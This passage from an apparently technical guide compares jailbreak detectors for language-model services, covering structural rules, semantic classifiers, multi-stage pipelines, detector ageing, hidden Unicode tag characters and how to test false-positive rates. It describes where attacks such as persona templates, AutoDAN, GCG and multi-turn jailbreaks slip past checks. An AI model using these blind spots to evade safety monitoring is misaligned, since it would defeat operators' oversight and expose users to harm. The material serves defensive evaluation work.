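At first, the predictions were almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.991, mostly because failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. They then hid more turns at the end of each conversation and compared their classifier with Llama Guard 4, a content classifier from Meta.

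| Turns available | AUC from the conversation's shape | AUC of Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | Not reported |
| 2 | 0.61 | Not reported |

Llama Guard did no better than chance after four turns. The shape classifier did somewhat better than chance after two, but its AUC of 0.61 is weak, about the same as the 60% for message length in chat logs. The comparison also favours the shape classifier, because the researchers trained it to predict these outcomes, while Meta designed Llama Guard to recognise harmful content.

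Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results don't show whether shape can distinguish an attack from a normal conversation. There is therefore no false-positive rate to compare with other checks. Cutting conversations to six turns also left only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks. The other 88% succeeded sooner, and an early warning would matter most in those cases.

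The study covers only one attack method and relies on a single automated judge. The researchers also computed the paths from the text of each message, so the paths depend on words and meanings. Ozmen and Majumdar still give some reason to examine how a conversation develops as well as what each message contains.

### How detectors age

The miss rate of Piet and colleagues' fixed detector rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months as jailbreak wording changed, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. At the usual base rate of jailbreaks, the detector went from missing fewer than one jailbreak per 100,000 prompts to missing about 15.

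The team prevented nearly all of this decline without new human labels. Each week, they used the detector to label the latest prompts, added these to its training data and retrained it. This worked as well as using correct labels because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector's own labels to stay accurate.

The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the team used only one week of this data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With correct labels every week, it missed 0.2%.

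Self-training also failed on abrupt changes. The detector caught only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts, two attack types absent from its training data. A second method, active monitoring, separates a suspected setup from its payload and tries the setup with ten known harmful requests on a small model. It flags the setup if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. This method caught 40% of AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts.

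Active monitoring classifies a setup by its effect, whatever the wording. It is less useful for familiar attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts in the main dataset, partly because it doesn't flag attempts that fail to produce a harmful answer.

Piet and colleagues did not test a structural rule over the same months, so it is unclear which approach becomes outdated faster. Phrase lists and template files need updates, but an operator can add a new phrase in minutes and see exactly what changed. Retraining a classifier takes longer and can change its decisions on prompts unrelated to the new jailbreak.

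### Classifiers in production

Semantic classifiers now need less computation and raise fewer false alarms than they used to, as Anthropic's classifiers show. The company trained the first version to enforce a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

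The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe works in two stages. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, checks every exchange while the model is answering. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it. The system evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because evaluating answers in isolation was a weakness of the first version.

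This system refused 0.05% of production traffic. The previous version added 23.7% to the model's computation, and this one added 3.5% of that amount, or about 0.8%. This is close to the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Cunningham and colleagues also report that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

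These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't include a detection rate on a public test set or the number of real attacks in the traffic, so readers can't calculate precision. The refusal rate is probably low partly because the subject is narrow, and few ordinary conversations involve weapons capable of mass casualties. A classifier that covered every kind of jailbreak might refuse more often.

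Classifiers that read a model's activations add little computation, which weakens one of the main arguments for structural rules, at least for companies that run their own models. An operator who rents access to someone else's model usually can't read its activations and would need a separate classifier. Using a large model as a judge can add several seconds to each reply.

### The two approaches side by side

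| | Structural rules | Semantic classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good for known templates and hidden characters; poor for new wording and plain requests | Much better for English setups in a single prompt; poor for many multi-turn attacks |
| False positives | Long documents, games, companion characters and, with careless Unicode rules, multilingual text | Innocent questions with alarming words, and legitimate prompts unlike the training data |
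| Cost | Very low, except for perplexity | From about 1% extra computation for Anthropic's system to several seconds per check for a large judge |
| Explainability | The operator can identify the feature that caused a flag | An embedding classifier gives only a score; a judge can give a written reason |
| Languages | Phrase lists need translation and length limits need adjustment; character rules need data for each script | Often tested only in English, with large gaps in the Bengali test |
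| Ageing | Someone has to add new phrases, templates and Unicode data | Accuracy declines as jailbreaks change, unless developers retrain the classifier |

Attackers who adapt to a check can defeat either approach.

The difference in explainability matters most when a user disputes a flag. If a structural rule flags a prompt for containing five statements that exempt the model from its developer's rules, a reviewer can verify this by reading the prompt. A judge's written reason is easier to understand than a bare score, but it is generated text and may not describe what determined the verdict.

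Language coverage is harder to compare because NVIDIA validated both its embedding classifier and its length rule only on English prompts. Hawkins and colleagues also excluded other languages. An operator using either approach needs separate error rates for each language.

A structural rule is better than a semantic classifier at detecting hidden characters. It can establish from the code points that a prompt contains a sentence in tag characters, whatever the language of the visible text. A semantic classifier can only estimate whether the prompt is a jailbreak, and an earlier program may remove the tag characters before the classifier receives the prompt.

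## Deciding what a flag does and testing the check

The error rates so far give every flag equal weight, but the harm from a wrong flag depends on what it triggers. A wrong flag that adds a line to a log does almost no harm, while one that closes an account can make someone lose months of work. An operator therefore has to decide what each signal triggers, then test the check with that response in mind.

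### Six responses to a flag

From the least to the most costly for the user, an operator can:

1. Log the flag and answer as usual.
2. Clean the text, for example by removing hidden characters, and answer the cleaned version.
3. Pass the prompt to a stronger check, which may delay the answer by a few seconds.
4. Ask the user about the prompt.
5. Refuse to answer.
6. Restrict the account, which also stops work that has nothing to do with the prompt.

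Restricting an account requires far better evidence than a count of flags. Suppose a service restricts any account that collects three flags in a year, and its check wrongly flags 0.42% of legitimate prompts, the published rate for NVIDIA's embedding classifier. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a year would get 4.2 wrong flags on average. If the flags fell at random, about 79% of such users would reach the limit. Someone using a companion app that resends the same setup with every message could reach it in three messages. A service should count only attempts that a human reviewer has confirmed towards a restriction.

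### Matching the response to the signal

| Signal | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stray tag characters in the chat box | Remove them, log the flag and show the user | No language needs them, and the user may have pasted them unknowingly |
| Tag characters in an email or web page | Remove them and warn the user about the source | The user is probably the target |
| A few leftover zero-width characters | Log at most | They often come from copying |
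| A word that mixes look-alike letters | Give a classifier a converted copy | Brand names and formulas also mix scripts |
| A long roleplay setup | Pass it to a stronger check | Most long setups are legitimate |
| A close match to a known jailbreak | Pass it to a stronger check | The user may be asking what the text does |
| A request that the stronger check judges harmful | Refuse | The evidence now concerns the payload |

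Removing Unicode tag characters works whether or not anyone meant harm, because it deletes the hidden text and leaves the visible prompt intact. A long roleplay setup can't be removed in the same way because it makes up most of the prompt, so the operator can only read it more closely.

Refusing prompts for their roleplay form also protects less than it once did. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried three well-known persona templates on 100 harmful requests, with up to five attempts at each. On Vicuna, an older open model, every template succeeded on at least 95 requests. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, no template succeeded on more than one request, while seven and five requests, respectively, succeeded without a template. Luo and Han suggest that newer models have had safety training against fixed personas. Other kinds of template still worked on both newer models, so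 long setups are still worth a closer look.

Asking the user about a flagged message makes sense only when an honest answer would help. A user who learns that their message contains hidden text can say whether they want to keep it. Asking whether a story is a jailbreak achieves nothing, because an attacker can say no.

### What cleaning can damage

Deleting every invisible character misspells some Persian words, and even AWS's narrower cleaning code turns a few flag emoji into plain black flags. Cleaning also causes problems when users ask about the characters themselves. A programmer might paste two strings that look identical and ask why their code treats them as different. If the service deletes the hidden character that caused the problem, the model receives two equal strings and will probably give a wrong answer. The service could avoid this by adding a short note for the model with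 the number of characters removed and their positions.

When a service changes a prompt, it should keep the original for review. A reviewer who has only the cleaned copy can't check why the rule fired or whether the cleaning changed the meaning. The original also lets the operator rerun old cases after correcting a rule. The record should list the code points of any invisible characters, since most text editors don't show them. It should also name the rule and its version, and state whether the user typed or pasted the text or the assistant fetched it. Flagged prompts can be very private, so the operator should limit who can read these records and delete them after a fixed period.

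### Two checks on a million prompts

An operator who already runs a classifier can use NVIDIA's length rule and embedding classifier as an example when deciding whether to add a structural heuristic, because both have published error rates. At the base rate of 0.27%, a million prompts contain about 2,740 jailbreaks and 997,260 legitimate prompts.

| What triggers a flag | Jailbreaks caught | Legitimate prompts flagged | Precision |
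|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule alone | 855 | 74,200 | 1.1% |
| Classifier alone | 2,621 | 4,190 | 38% |
| Both checks together | 817 | 312 | 72% |
| Either check | 2,658 | 78,000 | 3.3% |

If the checks make their errors independently, the rate at which both flag a prompt is the product of their separate rates. The classifier catches 95.65% of jailbreaks and the length rule catches 31.19%, so both catch 0.9565 × 0.3119, or 29.8%. If a flag from either check is enough, a jailbreak gets through only when both miss it, which happens for 0.0435 × 0.6881, or 3.0%, of jailbreaks.

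Accepting a flag from either check catches 37 more jailbreaks than the classifier alone but adds about 74,000 false flags, or roughly 2,000 for each extra jailbreak. Requiring both checks to flag a prompt nearly doubles precision but misses 1,804 of the 2,621 jailbreaks the classifier catches. Raising a classifier's threshold would probably give the same precision while missing far fewer jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues' detector also reached 72% precision at this base rate and missed only 4.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 70% when both checks are required here, though it was tested on different data.

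The length rule therefore adds almost nothing to detection and is a poor reason to block a prompt, but it could help human reviewers decide which of the classifier's flags to check first. Of the prompts that both checks flag, 72% would be jailbreaks, compared with 32% of those that only the classifier flags.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

These figures rest on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the errors are independent. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, gives the same multiplication rule for a two-stage check and warns that it often fails in practice. A second stage that repeats the first stage's mistakes adds nothing. The paper's example is two checks built from the same model family with different instructions.

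NVIDIA's two checks work differently, but both may flag roleplay. The length rule flags long, fluent prompts, and the classifier was trained on jailbreaks that often open with a scripted role. If all 4,190 of the classifier's false flags were long roleplay prompts, the length rule might flag all of them too. Requiring both checks to flag a prompt would then remove no false flags. It would still miss most of the jailbreaks, catching between about 735 and 855 however the errors overlap. Precision would be at most 17%, less than half that of the classifier alone.

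The case against accepting a flag from either the length rule or the classifier holds even if the two aren't independent. If the length rule caught all 119 jailbreaks that the classifier missed, and their false flags overlapped as much as possible, accepting either flag would still add nearly 600 false flags for each extra jailbreak caught.

The other assumption is that the rates from NVIDIA's two test sets would both hold on the same traffic. Rates can vary widely between tests. Wang and colleagues' results imply that Meta's Prompt Guard wrongly flagged only a few per cent of harmless but alarming questions. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 95% of the legitimate prompts in their main test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2026). They counted either of Prompt Guard's warning labels, injection or jailbreak, as a flag, which may explain part of the gap.

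### What multi-stage systems have achieved

Many systems save computation by using a fast check first to decide the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to a slower check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version in which a larger model examines only the prompts whose scores fall between two thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the larger model, which uses more computation.

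Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain, a pipeline that begins with simple filters. It develops an idea from PromptScreen, a December 2025 pipeline that normalizes text and classifies it by word frequencies. GuardChain first checks a prompt against a list of text patterns. A classifier then scores the prompt from 0 to 1 using word frequencies and eight features of form, including length and the share of capital letters. It passes prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 to a small neural network.

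The team tested GuardChain on 5,924 prompts from the same sources as its training data, and on 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from other sources. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

| Arrangement | F1, familiar sources | Attacks caught, new sources | Harmless prompts flagged, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier alone | 0.968 | 26% | 3 of 100 |
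| Patterns, then classifier | 0.909 | 28% | 3 of 100 |
| Patterns, classifier, neural network | 0.911 | 40% | 7 of 100 |
| Neural network alone | 0.960 | 97.5% | 42 of 100 |

Matching patterns before running the classifier made the check about 1.5 times as fast but less accurate. On familiar sources, the classifier alone made 199 errors, while the combined check's F1 of 0.909 implies around 600. Majhi and colleagues did not record how many prompts the pattern stage blocked or allowed. If that stage can only block a prompt or pass it to the classifier, it can't miss jailbreaks that the classifier alone would catch, so most of the extra errors were probably legitimate prompts that matched a pattern.

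On new sources, the patterns caught a single attack. The classifier gave most of the attacks it missed a confidently harmless score, so they never reached the neural network. The network therefore couldn't correct these errors, even though it had shared only 23% of its errors with a similar word-frequency classifier on familiar sources. The test was also harsh because some of the new sources, such as AdvBench, consist of plain harmful requests, which a classifier trained on jailbreak setups is unlikely to recognise.

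*CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity, reports a two-stage test on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones written to resemble them.

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast classifier, then a judge for doubtful cases | 94.4% | 14.8% |
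| Judge alone, on a smaller sample | 96.7% | 14.8% |

The combined system used the judge on about a third of the prompts and did nearly as well as the judge alone, so it saved computation. But it improved on the fast classifier with a lower threshold by only three of the 210 prompts (16.2% versus 14.8%).

Anthropic's system provides the most relevant figures for a live service. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on production traffic for a month from December 2025 with refusals turned off. The first stage sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that would mean 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. For an earlier two-stage version, the team had set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Used as a first stage, NVIDIA's length rule would send on more traffic, about 7.5%, but miss 69% of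 the jailbreaks.

The choice of second check also matters. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's activations. They found that its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the scores from both stages, not the second stage's score alone.

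Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, against a range of attacks and found no single best one. When they combined guards, any one guard could reject a prompt, so their false flags accumulated. They therefore dropped combinations that made the model much less useful on ordinary instructions before comparing how many attacks the rest stopped.

### Testing on the service's own traffic

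Because published rates transfer poorly, an operator has to test a check on prompts from its own users. A random sample should include only one prompt per user, so that one long game isn't counted many times. The check can run in log-only mode, as Anthropic's did, so that a bad threshold doesn't harm anyone during the test.

Since nearly all sampled prompts are legitimate, the labellers can read only the flagged prompts and an equal number of unflagged ones. In a sample of 30,000 prompts, NVIDIA's classifier would flag about 204 at its published rates, so the labellers would read about 410. They should see the prompts in mixed order without the verdicts, because someone who knows that a program flagged a prompt may look for reasons to agree.

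Two people should label each prompt independently. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, used this method to check whether 200 model answers were refusals. The labellers agreed on 90.5% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Deciding whether a long story is a jailbreak is probably harder, so the operator should report the agreement rate along with the error rates.

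A random sample of prompts gives little information about the detection rate. Even 30,000 prompts would contain only about 82 jailbreaks, and only one in every 8,300 unflagged prompts would be a missed jailbreak. To measure the rate, the operator needs a separate collection of recent jailbreaks, including any that reviewers have confirmed on the service.

The results should include separate false-positive rates for each language and type of use. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. The same check would wrongly flag a research chemist's questions far more often than a chemistry student's.

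Random traffic may also contain too few of the harmless prompts most likely to cause trouble. A second test set should collect them deliberately:

- games and companion characters with long lists of rules
- system prompts that a developer wants to improve
- known jailbreaks quoted by someone who asks how they work
- Persian, Hindi and Sinhala messages with joiners or non-joiners
- flag emoji, phonetic notation and formulas with Greek letters

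The operator should report the false-positive rate on this set separately.

### How many harmless prompts a test needs

A test with no false flags doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n legitimate prompts produce no false flags is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To show a false-flag rate below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 legitimate prompts with none flagged. A perfect result on the 210 harmless prompts in *CT0* would have shown only that the rate was below about 1.4%, and a perfect result on the 100 in GuardChain's second test only that it was below about 3%.

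Each false flag raises the number of prompts required.

| False flags in the test | 95% upper bound | Prompts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 |

Planning for more than 3,000 prompts is wise. If the true rate of false flags were 0.05%, comfortably below the target, 3,000 prompts would produce 1.5 of them on average, and the check would have only a 22% chance of passing with none. The operator should also fix the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the bound too optimistic.

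The same requirement applies to each group. An operator who wants to show a rate below 0.1% in each of ten languages needs at least 3,000 prompts per language, or 30,000 in total. For a language with only 300 prompts, the lowest bound the operator can show is 1%, and the report should give that figure instead of the overall average.

### Appeals and changing traffic

Users who receive a refusal need a way to challenge it, and the person who reviews the appeal should see the original prompt and the feature that triggered the flag. Appeals reveal only some mistakes. If NVIDIA's classifier wrongly refused 4,190 prompts in a million and users appealed 2% of those refusals, the operator would learn of about 84 of those mistakes. People who write in a language the support team doesn't read may appeal least. Reviewers should also check a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged.

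Prompts confirmed to have been flagged by mistake are good additions to the set of difficult harmless prompts. The operator should keep some of them out of training and threshold setting, or later tests will only measure how well the check handles prompts it was tuned on.

Jailbreak wording changes over time, as Piet and colleagues' ageing detector showed, and so does legitimate use. Adding file uploads brings in long documents, and launching in India brings in scripts that need joiners. Either change can invalidate an old false-positive rate. The operator should repeat the test after such changes, after each update to the model, the rules or the Unicode data, and at regular intervals. Weekly flag rates for each language can reveal a change sooner, although a rise could come from either more attacks or more false flags.

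### When the detector stops working

A check can also fail because its detector returns no verdict. NeMo Guardrails "fails open" when it can't reach its detector, letting prompts through without telling the application. According to NVIDIA, a timeout or an error response from the detector has the same effect.

A service can instead block every prompt until the detector is working again. On a service with a million prompts a day, an hour's outage affects about 41,700 prompts. Failing open would let through about 109 jailbreaks that the classifier would normally catch, though the model may refuse many of them. Failing closed would block about 41,600 legitimate prompts. Failing open is probably better for a general chatbot, but a service that can delete files or send money may have good reason to fail closed.

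*HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system for detecting attacks on water networks. When a check fails to complete, the system never treats the case as harmless and always passes it to a reviewing language model. A chat service could similarly pass the prompt to a backup classifier, or disable its riskiest tools until the detector is working again.

NVIDIA recommends monitoring the detector and pairing it with checks that don't call an external service. Simple structural rules, such as a scan for tag characters, suit this role well because they can run inside the application and keep working when the classifier's server is down.

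Monitoring should test the verdicts as well as the connection, because a server can respond normally while a wrong setting stops it from flagging anything. Every few minutes, the operator can send a harmless test prompt that the check should flag, and raise an alarm if the check misses it. On a large service, the flag count can also reveal a fault. At a million prompts a day, NVIDIA's classifier should flag about 280 an hour, so an hour without flags almost certainly means a fault. A service with 1,000 prompts a day would get only about seven flags a day, and often none for several hours, so its operator has to rely on the test prompt.
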